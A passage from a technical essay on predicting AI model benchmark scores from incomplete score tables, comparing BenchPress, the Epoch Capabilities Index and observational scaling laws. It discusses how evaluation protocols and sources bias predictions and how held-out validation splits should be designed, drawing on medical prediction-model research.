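| A group of models on a group of benchmarks | Partly the model offsets, partly the correction | Missing cells in the same block are raised too |
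| Isolated cells | Mostly random error | The prediction misses those cells, with little effect elsewhere |

The third row is the least obvious. Suppose each model is assigned a 1 if it belongs to the group and a 0 if not, and each benchmark is assigned a 1 or 0 in the same way. The product of the two numbers is 1 inside the block and 0 outside it, which is the form of one term in the correction. A developer's scaffold that helps its own models on agentic benchmarks could therefore be mistaken for greater agentic ability in those models.

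The fourth row depends on how many scores the model has. A single score that is one standard deviation too high raises the offset by 0.03 for a model with 31 scores, the average in this table, but by 0.2 for a new model with five.

### The evidence for rank 2

Zeng and Papailiopoulos give two kinds of evidence that two factors are enough. First, they hid known scores and predicted them with Soft-Impute, a simpler completion method, at different ranks. Soft-Impute fills the gaps with guesses, finds the closest table of the chosen rank, replaces the guesses with that table's values, and repeats. The median percentage error was lowest at rank 2 for both raw scores and logits.

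A predictor could do well on this test by copying from a near-identical sibling of the target model. The test was therefore repeated with the newest 17 models removed as a block, and each was predicted from older models and two thirds of its own scores. Rank 2 was still best for logits, but the first three ranks were hard to tell apart for raw scores.

The second kind of evidence comes from subtables with no missing cells. Singular value decomposition splits such a table into components, ordered by how much of the variation between models each explains. If a table has $k$ components, the largest two must explain at least $2/k$ of the variation. The last column, added here for comparison, gives this lower bound.

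| Benchmarks | Models | First component | First two | Lowest possible for two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42 | 90.4% | 97.6% | 50% |
| 7 | 11 | 78.2% | 91.2% | 29% |
| 10 | 7 | 86.5% | 95.0% | 33% |
| 13 | 6 | 89.6% | 95.9% | 40% |

The observed values are far above the bound, so the scores clearly have a lot in common. But the subtables are small. The one with 42 models covers only four benchmarks, and the one with 13 benchmarks covers only six models. They also contain the best-documented models and benchmarks, which may follow a simpler pattern than the rest. The first component alone explains most of the variation, so the evidence for a second factor comes mainly from the hidden-score test.

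That test also used a slightly different predictor. Soft-Impute at rank 2 describes each model with two numbers, while BenchPress uses three because it adds a rank-2 correction to a model offset. Zeng and Papailiopoulos set the rank of the correction to 2 based on the Soft-Impute result and did not tune it separately.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos interpret the first component as general capability. All 133 benchmarks contribute to it in the same direction, and its ranking of the models is close to their ranking by average standardised score (rank correlation 0.893). The second component has long-context and coding benchmarks at one end and agentic search and competition mathematics at the other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks above the much stronger GPT-5.5 on it, so it doesn't measure overall strength. It may reflect real differences in skill or, as they mention, how much developers trained their models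 on similar tasks. A source effect confined to certain models and benchmarks could also contribute, and a good fit at rank 2 can't rule that out.

### Item response theory and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Item response theory, which Batzner and colleagues applied to individual questions, can be adapted to whole benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use a version that also gives each benchmark a slope:

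$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

$C_m$ is the capability of the AI model, $D_b$ is the difficulty of the benchmark, and the slope $\alpha_b$ controls how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

Predicted scores stay the same if we add the same amount to every capability and difficulty, or if we double them all and halve the slopes. To fix the scale, Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They estimate capabilities of 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, which correspond to expected WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. On a harder benchmark, the same gap in capability could produce a much larger difference in scores.

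The logit of the formula is $\alpha_b C_m - \alpha_b D_b$, which is the product of one number for the model and one for the benchmark, plus a term that depends only on the benchmark. In this sense it is similar to BenchPress but simpler. But Ho and colleagues estimate capabilities and difficulties together, so a strong model gets credit for doing well on a benchmark that only strong models take.

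They fitted the formula by regularised least squares to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models scored on three or fewer. The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the approach to data that Epoch AI keeps updating, and Epoch AI's *Overview* lists the number of benchmarks as 41. The index is now fitted with a Bayesian version of the paper's method, which also estimates uncertainty, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. The older method still produces the separate scores for fields such as mathematics, according to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*. The published scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

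Ho and colleagues report that the formula explains on average 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. These figures measure apparent performance, because they compare the fitted values with the scores used to fit them, so they probably overstate how well the method works. Epoch AI finds a median correlation of 0.90 between individual benchmarks and the index, but notes that a strong correlation is expected because each benchmark is an input to the index.

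Epoch AI and Ho and colleagues are open about the limits of the method:

- One number can't describe a model's whole profile. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which tests models on images.
- Difficulties of the hardest benchmarks are probably too high, because nearly all the models tested so far score close to zero on them.
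- Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, although the underlying answers would be the same.
- Developers can train for particular benchmarks, which inflates the estimated capability of their models. Epoch AI sees some evidence that this is more common among open-weight models.
- Developers may publish only their better results. Epoch AI tries to limit the bias by running its own evaluations and by using independent leaderboards, both of which report results whether or not they are flattering.

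The first of these limits shows how hard it is to tell a model's skill from the effects of the test protocol. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI analysed nearly the same data and called the second component "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. If the coding scores had come from Anthropic, a favourable scaffold could have produced that pattern. But Epoch AI ran SWE-bench Verified itself with a consistent setup, which makes real specialisation more likely, though a shared scaffold can still suit some models better than others.

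A protocol that raises most of a model's scores raises its capability $C_m$, just as it raises the model offset in BenchPress. A protocol that affects a whole benchmark changes $D_b$, and possibly $\alpha_b$. The index has no term for effects limited to particular models on particular benchmarks, so any part of them not included in $C_m$ or $D_b$ becomes random error. The index is therefore less prone than BenchPress to misrepresenting such an effect as a model's special talent, but also less able to predict a real talent.

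An unusual protocol can distort a benchmark's estimated difficulty, and therefore the estimated capabilities of models that were never tested under that protocol. Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 1 and a true difficulty of 2, and other benchmarks have placed a group of models at a capability of 2. These models should score 50%, but a favourable protocol gives them 60%. The fit then lowers the benchmark's estimated difficulty to about 1.6, because the logit of 60% is 0.4. Another model with a true capability of 2 that scores 50% under an ordinary protocol will appear to have a capability of 1.6. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models improve by 0.55 units a year, so this error equals almost nine months of progress. The model's other scores would reduce the error, which is one benefit of the index's minimum of four benchmarks per model.

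When a model had scores under several evaluation settings, Ho and colleagues kept the highest, which adds a further upward bias to their data. Even if the settings were equally good, this would favour models that people test often. With independent random errors of three points, the best of two scores is on average 1.7 points too high, and the best of five is 3.5 points too high.

### Observational scaling laws

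Ordinary scaling laws predict how performance improves with training compute, and researchers usually estimate them by training a series of models. In 2024, Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto proposed using the published scores of existing models instead. Their observational scaling laws reduce each model's scores on a fixed set of standard benchmarks to a few capability measures. Within a model family, these measures rise steadily with the logarithm of training compute. A separate regression then predicts each target, such as performance on an agentic task, from the capability measures.

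The method needs a nearly complete table. According to Zeng and Papailiopoulos, the original data was missing less than 5% of its entries, and the largest completion task covered two targets and 22 models. The BenchPress table is mostly empty, so they tried two ways of filling in the missing inputs.

| Method | Median absolute error | Median percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| Observational scaling laws, eight best-covered benchmarks with gaps filled | 5.94 points | 9.85% |
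| Observational scaling laws, whole table filled first | 12.17 points | 21.87% |
| BenchPress | 4.63 points | 7.77% |

The second version had a larger error than guessing each benchmark's average (10.04 points), so most of its error probably came from the filled-in values. The first version is the fairer comparison with BenchPress. Its error was 1.31 points higher, which Zeng and Papailiopoulos suggest is partly because it ignores all of a model's scores outside the eight benchmarks. The comparison is not exact, because each median covers only the cells that method predicted.

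Zeng and Papailiopoulos consider a method built around scaling better suited than BenchPress to a target model stronger than every model in the table, because BenchPress then has no similar model to learn from. Their comparison doesn't test that case, and they don't conclude that observational scaling laws are weaker in general.

Source effects on the fixed set of benchmarks change a model's capability measures, and therefore its predictions for every target. With only eight inputs, each has more influence. In a simple average of eight scores, an error of one standard deviation in one score shifts the result by 0.125 standard deviations, about four times the shift in an average of 31. An unusual protocol on a benchmark outside the fixed set can't affect the capability measures. If one laboratory ran the whole fixed set with the same harness, a uniform shift would be harmless because the regressions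 would adjust to it. A protocol effect on the target benchmark is absorbed by that benchmark's regression if it affects all the scores, and mostly becomes random error if it affects only a few.

### Adding a protocol term

A predictor could instead give the protocol a number of its own. If $y_{mbp}$ is the logit of the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ under protocol $p$, the simplest extension of BenchPress is

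$$y_{mbp} = a_m + c_b + u_m\cdot v_b + \gamma_p + \varepsilon_{mbp},$$

where $a_m$ and $c_b$ are the model and benchmark offsets, $\gamma_p$ is the protocol effect and $\varepsilon_{mbp}$ is random error. One protocol serves as the reference, with $\gamma_p = 0$. The offsets need fitting together with $\gamma_p$, because a plain row average would absorb the protocol effect again. A cell can now hold several scores, and each prediction must name a protocol.

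In the invented table from the first section, Model B scored 70 in maths according to its developer and 62 on the leaderboard, a score added later. In logits these are 0.85 and 0.49, so the leaderboard's effect is −0.36. Model C has only leaderboard scores, 60 in maths and 40 in coding. Removing the effect from these gives 68 and 49 under the developers' protocol, just below Model B's 70 and 50. If Model C trails Model B by the same small average gap in science, where Model B scored 64, its predicted score is about 62 under the developers' protocol and 54 on the leaderboard.

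A single number per protocol is often too simple, since the harness effect on MMLU varied from model to model. The shifts follow a pattern, however. A straight line fitted to the five pairs of HELM and EleutherAI scores has a slope of 0.48, so the EleutherAI harness roughly halved the differences between models. Allowing for this reduces the standard deviation of the unexplained differences from 9.3 points to 3.7, although Falcon 40B is still five points off the line. Five models are too few to trust the exact figures. They do suggest giving each combination of benchmark and protocol its own difficulty and slope in the Epoch formula:

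$$\text{score}(m,b,p) = \sigma\big(\alpha_{bp}(C_m - D_{bp})\big).$$

This amounts to splitting a benchmark's column into one column per protocol. Each model has the same capability across these columns, so models tested under more than one protocol link them. Each new column has fewer scores than the original, so a penalty should pull the slopes and difficulties of a benchmark's different protocols towards each other when data are scarce.

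Either version needs a protocol label on every score and some models tested under both protocols, since otherwise low scores could reflect either a harsh protocol or weak models. The number of shared models needed depends on how much the effect varies between models. With the 9.3-point spread between the two MMLU harnesses, five shared models give a standard error of 4.2 points for the average shift, and reducing that to one point would take about 86. Estimating a slope also requires both weak and strong models, because models of similar ability would fall at nearly the same place on the line.

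Each score record in the BenchPress data can hold labels for the reasoning effort, tools, judge and harness behind the number, and for whether these match the model's usual setting. A laboratory that wants predictions under its own protocol could supply the missing pairs by rerunning benchmarks already in the table on models chosen from across the range of ability.

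## Choosing which results to hold out

A protocol term, or any other refinement of a predictor, is useful only if it makes the predictions people need more accurate. Whether a test can show this depends on which scores the researcher holds out.

### The random-cell test

Zeng and Papailiopoulos measured BenchPress's median error of 4.63 points by hiding random cells throughout the table. They hid a share of every model's known scores, fitted BenchPress to what was left, and compared its predictions with the hidden scores. Three rounds for each of ten random seeds produced about 20,000 predictions. (They give the hidden share as half, but other parts of their description imply a third.)

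Guessing each benchmark's mean gave an error of about 10 points. A stronger baseline, with an error of about 8, assumes that a model is the same number of standard deviations above or below average on every benchmark. This baseline is essentially BenchPress without its rank-2 correction, so the correction provides more than half of BenchPress's improvement over the benchmark means. Part of that gain probably comes from repairing the model offset, which compares a model only with others on the same benchmarks.

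BenchPress had lower errors than the benchmark median on both HELM (2.87 points against 4.12) and Every Eval Ever (2.89 against 7.00). This is good evidence that the method works on more than one table, but it doesn't test whether the method can predict scores from a new source. HELM's scores all come from one organisation's harness. Every Eval Ever mixes sources, but 71% of its runs came through one contributor, and hiding random cells leaves most of each source's other scores in the fitting data. A better test would be to fit BenchPress to one collection and predict the same models' scores in the other.

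Hiding scores at random can reward a predictor for learning a source's protocol. If a favourable protocol raised all of a developer's scores, it raised both the hidden score and the scores used to predict it, so the prediction looks accurate.

Medical statisticians have the same objection to random splits. Debray, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, give guidance on reporting studies that pool patients from several hospitals or trials. They call a random split a weak and inefficient form of internal validation. In a small dataset, a random split leaves too few patients for both fitting and testing, and in a large one the two parts differ only by chance.

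### Five ways to split a score table

Leakage occurs when the fitting data contain information about the test scores that a user of the predictor would not have, and it makes the measured error too low. What counts as leakage therefore depends on how the predictor will be used. A sibling model's scores are fair evidence for someone predicting the next version of a known model, but not for someone predicting a new company's first release.

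| What the researcher withholds | Task it tests | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Random cells | Filling a missing cell for a known model | Scores from the same report, sibling models, overlapping benchmarks |
| Whole AI models | Predicting a new AI model | Siblings, later models, and revealed scores that share the hidden scores' protocol |
| Model families | Predicting a new AI model with no known relatives | Models derived from the family, and the developer's scores for its competitors |
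| Benchmarks | Predicting a new benchmark | Other versions or subsets of the benchmark, and indices that include it |
| Sources | Predicting a score from a new source or protocol | Copies of the withheld scores in other reports |

**Whole models.** The researcher hides all but a few of a model's scores, which the predictor uses to place the model, and predicts the rest. Zeng and Papailiopoulos used this type of test, with the newest 17 models held out as a block, to check the choice of rank 2. They estimated the uncertainty of the result by resampling whole models instead of single scores. This is the right unit because one unusual model can produce thirty large errors at once, and treating them as independent would make the estimate look too precise. When splitting by model, the researcher usually also needs to order the models by release date.

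**Model families.** Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested something close to this split by removing all other models from the target's provider and keeping half of the target's own scores. The change in error had a p-value of 0.011 for percentage errors and 0.094 for absolute errors, both above their threshold of 0.01. (The p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if the provider's other models made no difference.) They conclude that BenchPress relies on models with similar score profiles, whoever made them. Removing the models that correlated most strongly with the target did raise the error significantly, which supports this conclusion. But 0.011 is only just above the threshold, and a non-significant result is weak evidence that the provider's other models don't matter.

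Family boundaries can also be unclear. The BenchPress table lists DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B among DeepSeek's models, but it is a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. A split by provider would leave it in the fitting data when the researcher withholds Meta's models. A careful split would withhold it whenever either family is withheld.

BenchPress cannot predict results on a benchmark that has no scores yet, because it needs the benchmark's mean and standard deviation to turn its result into a score. A researcher has to reveal a few models' scores on that benchmark first. Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed all the other benchmarks in a target's category, such as mathematics, and found no significant change in error across 43 targets. But they kept half of the target's own scores, so the result applies to partly scored benchmarks with no others in their category, not to new benchmarks.

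To hold out results by source, the researcher needs to know who ran each evaluation, which may differ from who published it. A developer's release post often lists competitors' scores, and some of those may be copied from the competitors' own reports. If the researcher withholds OpenAI's reports but keeps another company's post that copies their numbers, the withheld scores remain in the training data. Two identical values for the same model and benchmark may indicate a copy, especially if they agree to a decimal place.

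Real uses often combine these tasks, and the split should combine them too. For example, a test of how well a model predicts what an independent laboratory will measure for a new AI model should hold out both that laboratory's results and the new model's later scores.

### Leave-one-source-out validation

Leave-one-source-out validation tests the predictor on every source in turn. For a score table, one round has six steps:

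1. Choose a source $s$ and remove every score it produced, including copies in other reports.
2. Rebuild the table from the remaining scores. Merge duplicate names, settle conflicts between sources and apply the filters again.
3. Recalculate each benchmark's mean and standard deviation, and choose the rank, the penalty and any other settings using only the remaining sources.
4. Fit the predictor.
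5. Predict the removed scores, and count those for which the predictor can't give a prediction.
6. Record the errors under the source's name, return its scores and go on to the next source.

If $y_{mbs}$ is the score that source $s$ reported for model $m$ on benchmark $b$, the error is

$$e_{mbs} = \hat{f}^{(-s)}(m,b) - y_{mbs},$$

where $\hat{f}^{(-s)}$ is the predictor from the round without source $s$. As de Jong, Moons and colleagues (2021), in *Developing more generalizable prediction models from pooled studies*, point out, the results can't simply be averaged as in ordinary cross-validation. An analysis of how much the error differs between sources needs to separate real differences from chance. After the last round, the researcher fits the final predictor to all sources, a step that *Developing clinical prediction models*, a guide for medical researchers, also recommends.

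Steps 2 and 3 are easy to skip, because it is much quicker to build the table once and repeat only the fit. Suppose the filter requires at least eight scores per benchmark, and one benchmark has nine, three of them from the source under test. The benchmark passes the filter in the full table but fails once that source is removed, so someone who had never seen the source would have no prediction for it. If the researcher filtered the table before removing the source, the test would include predictions that the real procedure could not make. Collins and colleagues likewise require every round of cross-validation to repeat the steps that built the original model.

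Takada, Nijman and colleagues (2021), in *Internal-external cross-validation helped to evaluate the generalizability of prediction models*, applied the method to heart failure. They used the records of 871,687 people aged 55 or over, 43,987 of whom developed heart failure, from 225 general practices in England. They compared eight models of a patient's risk. The simplest used age, sex, smoking and ethnicity and had four coefficients. The most complex used eight predictors, with nonlinear effects and interactions, and had 66 coefficients. They fitted each model to 224 practices, tested it on the remaining one and repeated this until every practice had been the test set, making 1,800 fits in total.

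| Heart failure model | c statistic | Range expected in a new practice | Observed cases divided by predicted | Range expected in a new practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 coefficients | 0.792 | 0.741 to 0.835 | 0.957 | 0.598 to 1.532 |
| 8 coefficients | 0.808 | 0.756 to 0.852 | 0.950 | 0.640 to 1.408 |
| 66 coefficients | 0.806 | 0.744 to 0.856 | 0.935 | 0.572 to 1.530 |

The ranges are 95% prediction intervals. On average, the eight-coefficient model predicted slightly too many cases. Its average ratio of 0.950 is quite precise (95% confidence interval 0.922 to 0.977), but a new practice could plausibly have 36% fewer cases than predicted or 41% more. A random split of the patients would have put patients from all 225 practices in both parts, so it could not have shown this spread. The most complex model discriminated no better than the eight-coefficient model, and its calibration varied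 more between practices. Takada and colleagues conclude that local adjustment may be inevitable however much data the developers have.

Takada and colleagues' second example compares the method with ordinary internal validation, using data on deaths from cardiovascular disease among 16,280 stroke patients in 14 countries. Bootstrapping, which tests a model on random resamples of the same patients, favoured models with more predictors. When the researchers withheld one cluster at a time, they found that the additional predictors also made discrimination less consistent across clusters, which the bootstrap results had not shown.

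*Untapped potential of multicenter studies*, a review of cardiovascular risk models, warns that withholding one centre at a time doesn't guarantee that a model will work in settings absent from the data. The 225 practices, for example, all belonged to one country's health system. Similarly, if every source in a score table is a developer reporting on its own models, accurate predictions for each omitted developer are little evidence that predictions for an independent laboratory's results will be accurate. De Jong and colleagues also note that if patients are exchangeable across clusters, the method gives the same kind of information as ordinary cross-validation.

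### When a source takes its models with it

When a researcher holds out a general practice, they still have each patient's age, sex and other predictors to predict from. BenchPress, however, describes an AI model only by its scores, and holding out a source may remove all of them. In the invented table from the first section, every score for Model C came from the leaderboard, so holding out the leaderboard would leave no scores from which to predict Model C's results.

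The removed scores therefore fall into separate groups, and a single error for all of them would be misleading:

- If another source has scored the same model on the same benchmark, that score is in the fitting data. The error then mostly reflects how far the two sources disagree.
- If the model has scores from other sources, but not on this benchmark, the error measures what a user wants to know about a new source.
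- If the model has no other scores, the predictor cannot place it, and the researcher should report how many such cases there are.

The last group could be large. According to one of Zeng and Papailiopoulos's two accounts, four in five scores in the BenchPress table come from the model's own developer. OpenAI developed 20 of the 84 models. The filter makes the problem worse, because a model with a dozen independent scores falls below the minimum of 15 once its developer's scores are removed.

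Revealing a few of the removed scores to keep these models usable changes the test. For example, suppose a researcher wants to predict Model C's leaderboard score in coding, which is 40. Model B's developer reported scores of 70 in maths and 50 in coding, and every score on the leaderboard is eight points lower than the developer's figure.

| Revealed maths score for Model C | Gap to Model B | Predicted coding score | Error |
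|---|---|---|---|
| 60, from the leaderboard | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| 68, from Model C's developer | 2 | 48 | 8 |

The rows differ only in the source of the revealed score. A revealed leaderboard score already contains the leaderboard's effect, and the simple rule carries that effect into its prediction. Revealing leaderboard scores is a fair test for someone who will run a few benchmarks under the same protocol as the rest. But someone who has a developer's published scores and wants to predict what the leaderboard would report needs a test where the revealed scores come from sources other than the leaderboard.

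### A new source has no offset

The protocol effect $\gamma_p$ in the extended version of BenchPress can correct for a source only if the fitting data include scores from that source, because the offset is estimated from those scores.

Zhang, Do and Lee (2026), in *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models*, examine this problem in hospitals. They compare ordinary linear regression, which ignores the hospital a patient comes from, with a mixed-effects model, which gives each hospital its own intercept. The intercepts come from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a variance of $\tau^2$. For a hospital in the fitting data, the mixed model estimates the intercept from past patients. For a new hospital, it has to use the mean of zero, so it predicts from the common coefficients alone, exactly as ordinary regression does. The expected squared error in a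 new hospital is

$$E + \tau^2 + \sigma^2,$$

where $E$ is the error from estimating the common coefficients, $\tau^2$ is the variance between hospitals and $\sigma^2$ is the variance among patients within a hospital.

The mixed model can reduce only $E$. It accounts for the similarity of patients from the same hospital, so another hundred patients from one hospital add less information than a hundred from several. In theory, this gives coefficients at least as precise as those of ordinary regression if the model is correct and the variances are known. In practice, the variances are also estimated, so Zhang and colleagues ran simulations to see how much of the benefit remains. They tested each fitted model on 50 new clusters with 1,000 observations each and repeated every setting 1,000 times. The table gives mean squared errors for training clusters of equal size. The second column, added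 here, is $\tau^2 + \sigma^2$, the error that would remain with perfect coefficients.

| Training data | Unavoidable error | Ordinary regression | Mixed model | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 observations, 10 clusters, 10 predictors | 5.00 | 5.66 | 5.47 | 3.4% |
| 50 observations, 10 clusters, 10 predictors | 5.00 | 6.72 | 5.82 | 12.5% |
| 200 observations, 10 clusters, 50 predictors | 5.00 | 6.97 | 5.79 | 16.7% |
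| 1,000 observations, 10 clusters, 10 predictors | 5.00 | 5.48 | 5.45 | 0.7% |
| 1,000 observations, 50 clusters, 10 predictors | 5.00 | 5.09 | 5.05 | 0.8% |

The mixed model helped most when few observations or many predictors made the coefficients hard to estimate. Neither method's error could fall below 5.00, and differences between clusters accounted for 4.00 of that. The last two rows are the most relevant to score tables. With 1,000 observations from ten clusters, the mixed model's error was still 0.45 above the minimum, but with 1,000 observations from 50 clusters it was within 0.05. If score tables behave similarly, adding new sources will improve predictions about an unseen source more than adding further scores from the same few developers.

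In a second simulation, the effect of one predictor also varied between clusters. A mixed model with only an intercept for each cluster still beat ordinary regression, and one that also gave each cluster its own slope did better still. The EleutherAI harness is an example of a source with its own slope, because it roughly halved the differences between models on MMLU.

The hospital data came from eICU, a database of intensive care stays in the United States. Zhang and colleagues predicted the logarithm of the length of stay with 37 terms. They ranked 206 hospitals by how far their average stay was from the overall average, held out the 20 furthest from it for testing (626 stays), and fitted both models to the next ten (813 stays).

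| Test patients | Ordinary regression | Mixed model | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| New patients in the ten known hospitals | 0.2233 | 0.2007 | 10.13% |
| Patients in the 20 new hospitals | 0.5599 | 0.5319 | 5.00% |

In the known hospitals, the mixed model could use each hospital's intercept. In the new hospitals, its only advantage was better common coefficients, and its error was lower in all ten repetitions of the fit. Those repetitions are much weaker evidence than ten separate studies would be, because they used overlapping training data and the same 20 test hospitals.

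Zhang and colleagues describe the analysis as a stress test and warn against expecting a 5% improvement at a typical hospital. Differences between hospitals made up 57% of the variation in the test set but only 3% in the full database, so the usual benefit is probably smaller. The gap between 0.20 and 0.53 also reflects the choice of unusual hospitals, not just the missing intercept.

For score tables, suppose that source effects have a standard deviation of 5 points and that the other errors have a standard deviation of 4. (Both numbers are invented.) With the offset known, the root-mean-square error is 4 points. For a new source it is $\sqrt{5^2 + 4^2} = 6.4$ points, and no improvement in fitting the old table can lower it. A few scores from the new source can. If $n$ of them overlap with predictions from the old table, the best estimate of the offset leaves a variance of

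$$\frac{\tau^2\,\sigma^2/n}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n}.$$

With five such scores, this variance is 2.8, and the root-mean-square error falls to $\sqrt{16 + 2.8} = 4.3$ points. De Jong and colleagues similarly suggest choosing the intercept that best fits a held-out cluster when it has enough data, and using the mean intercept otherwise. A researcher who does this in validation should leave the scores used to estimate the offset out of the error calculation. The result then applies only to new sources that have already supplied a few scores.

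### Duplicates, tuning and memorised scores

Zeng and Papailiopoulos's merging rules removed many near-duplicates that a predictor could copy from, but their list of 133 benchmarks still contains some overlaps. It includes both Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions, and a text-only version with 2,158. It also includes both GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, and the full set of 448 that they come from. The models include two versions of GPT-4o released six months apart.

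Predicting a benchmark's text-only score from its full score is useful to someone who has only the full score, but it is poor evidence that BenchPress can predict a benchmark that shares no questions with the rest. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested how much closely correlated benchmarks help by removing every benchmark whose correlation with the target was at least 0.85, and the errors rose significantly. Many of the removed benchmarks will have been separate tests of similar skills, so only part of the rise is due to duplicated questions. Reporting the error with and without shared questions would show how much.

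Tuning on the test data is a subtler form of leakage. If a researcher tries many settings and reports the lowest test error, some of the apparent advantage is luck. Zeng and Papailiopoulos guarded against this with nested validation. In each round, they hid some cells within the fitting data, chose the settings with the lowest error on those, and only then used the test cells. BenchPress's final settings came first among 203 candidates on the inner cells, with a median error of 5.20 points. This was higher than 4.63, probably because the inner fits had fewer scores to learn from. They consulted the test results when adopting this method, but the fifteen best configurations differed by only 0.05 points, so any bias from that choice must be tiny. They had chosen the rank earlier using the same test cells, and the nested procedure did not revisit it.

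Nested validation does not help if the inner split tests the wrong task. An inner split that withholds random cells selects the best settings for filling random cells. A predictor for new sources might need a stronger penalty or a lower rank, and the researcher would find that out only by withholding sources in the inner split as well. De Jong and colleagues built a selection method on this principle. It adds predictors to a medical model one at a time and judges them by both the average performance in held-out clusters and its variation between clusters. In their two examples, with 20 cohorts and 11 diagnostic studies, improving average performance sometimes conflicted with reducing variation.

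Withholding sources also gives researchers a new way to tune on test results. Collins and colleagues mention that researchers could respond to poor performance on a cluster by dropping it and developing a new model. This may be justified, for example if the source's records are faulty. But if a researcher drops the three worst sources and reports the error on the rest, that figure no longer estimates the error on a new source, which may resemble one of the three.

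A language model used as a predictor may have memorized the held-out scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to predict the same hidden cells that BenchPress predicted. Each request included the target benchmark's scores for the five models most correlated with the target model. One version of the requests used the real names of the models and benchmarks, and the other used anonymous names.

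| Predictor | Names | Median absolute error | Median percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Real | 3.50 points | 5.86% |
| GPT-5.5 | Anonymous | 4.70 points | 7.89% |
| BenchPress | Not used | 4.63 points | 7.77% |

GPT-5.5 was clearly better than BenchPress when it was given real names, but about equal without them. The 1.20-point difference between its two results could come from legitimate knowledge, such as what a benchmark tests or which models are good at coding, or from recalling the published score. Only the legitimate knowledge would help predict the result of an evaluation that nobody has run. The experiment can't separate the two, but a test restricted to scores published after GPT-5.5's training data ends could. Until someone runs that test, 3.50 points is not a safe estimate of GPT-5.5's error on unmeasured scores.

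### Measured cells are not predictions

The most quoted BenchPress result after the 4.63 points is that five benchmarks are enough to predict a model's scores with a median error of 3.93 points. The five are GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, the programming contest rating Codeforces, the knowledge test MMLU-Pro and the puzzle test ARC-AGI-1. For each model, Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept only its scores on these five, left all other models' rows intact, and predicted the rest. They then took the median error over all 2,604 known cells, counting the scores they had kept as predictions with zero error. The calculation therefore includes the five benchmarks, although they describe the result as the error on the "remaining score profile".

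The test on new models also counted cells that had already been measured when it calculated the median error. With this method, someone who measured 51 of 100 cells and guessed the other 49 at random would report a median error of zero.

The effect on the median error of 3.93 points is smaller but could still matter. Each of the five benchmarks has between 8 and 84 scores, so between 40 and 420 of the 2,604 errors are automatic zeros. The median over all cells is therefore somewhere between the 40th percentile of the errors on real predictions (if there are 420 zeros) and the 49th (if there are 40). The median for predicted cells alone is above 3.93 points, by an amount that depends on the distribution of errors.

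The zeros also affect which benchmarks look useful. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the five benchmarks one at a time, each time adding the one that lowered the overall error most. Adding a benchmark with 80 known scores sets 80 errors to zero even if it doesn't help predict any other scores, so the method favours benchmarks that many developers report.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also chose the benchmarks on the same table that they used to measure the error. Five steps with up to 133 candidates each required 655 comparisons, and the lowest error among so many is partly luck. They acknowledge this and warn against reading the result as an estimate for other tables. The same applies to their cheaper set of five, which had an error of 4.55 points. Neither error is comparable with the 4.63 points from the random-cell test, which hid part of every row and so gave BenchPress less data. The test may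 also overstate the error for a user who runs all five benchmarks, because many models in the table lack scores on some of them and their predictions rest on fewer than five scores.

A fair test of prediction from five benchmarks would choose the five using one group of models, use them to predict the remaining scores of a separate group, and calculate the error only on scores that the predictor had not seen. The scores on the five benchmarks should also come from different sources than the scores being predicted, because a laboratory usually runs the five itself and wants to know what others will report for the rest.

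## Detecting differences between sources

When a researcher withholds a source and predicts its scores, the error combines the effects of the source's protocol, its choice of AI models and chance. The most direct way to isolate the protocol's effect is to compare two sources' scores for the same model on the same benchmark.

### Paired scores

If sources A and B both scored model $m$ on a benchmark, the paired difference is $d_m = y_{mA} - y_{mB}$. The model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty cancel, which leaves the difference between the sources plus noise. The mean of these differences estimates the average gap between the sources, and their standard deviation, $s_d$, measures how much the gap varies across models.

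The five MMLU pairs from the first section show why both numbers matter. The EleutherAI scores were on average 4.8 points below the HELM scores, and the differences had a standard deviation of 9.3. The mean has a standard error of 4.2 points, so an ordinary t-test finds no significant average shift (p = 0.31). But the spread is far too large to be chance. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, so sampling noise would give a paired difference a standard deviation $\sigma_d$ of at most 0.6 points. Subtracting the noise variance leaves the real variation between models:

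$$\hat\omega^2 = s_d^2 - \sigma_d^2 = 9.3^2 - 0.6^2 \approx 86,$$

so $\hat\omega$ is still about 9.3 points. Someone who tested only the mean could have treated the two harnesses as interchangeable.

Plotting each difference against the average of its two scores can help explain a spread like this. Here, the plot would show that the EleutherAI harness compresses the scale, as described earlier, which is much easier to correct than random disagreement.

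The test depends on a good estimate of the noise. Zeng and Papailiopoulos, citing earlier work, note that random decoding can move a score by 1 to 3 points between runs with identical prompts, while a change of harness can move it by more than 5. A single pair of scores two points apart is therefore weak evidence of any difference between the sources. If both sources publish their marks for every question, the noise is easier to estimate and usually smaller. Suppose that, of $N$ questions, $b$ were right only in source A's run and $c$ only in source B's. The score difference is $(b-c)/N$, and its standard error is

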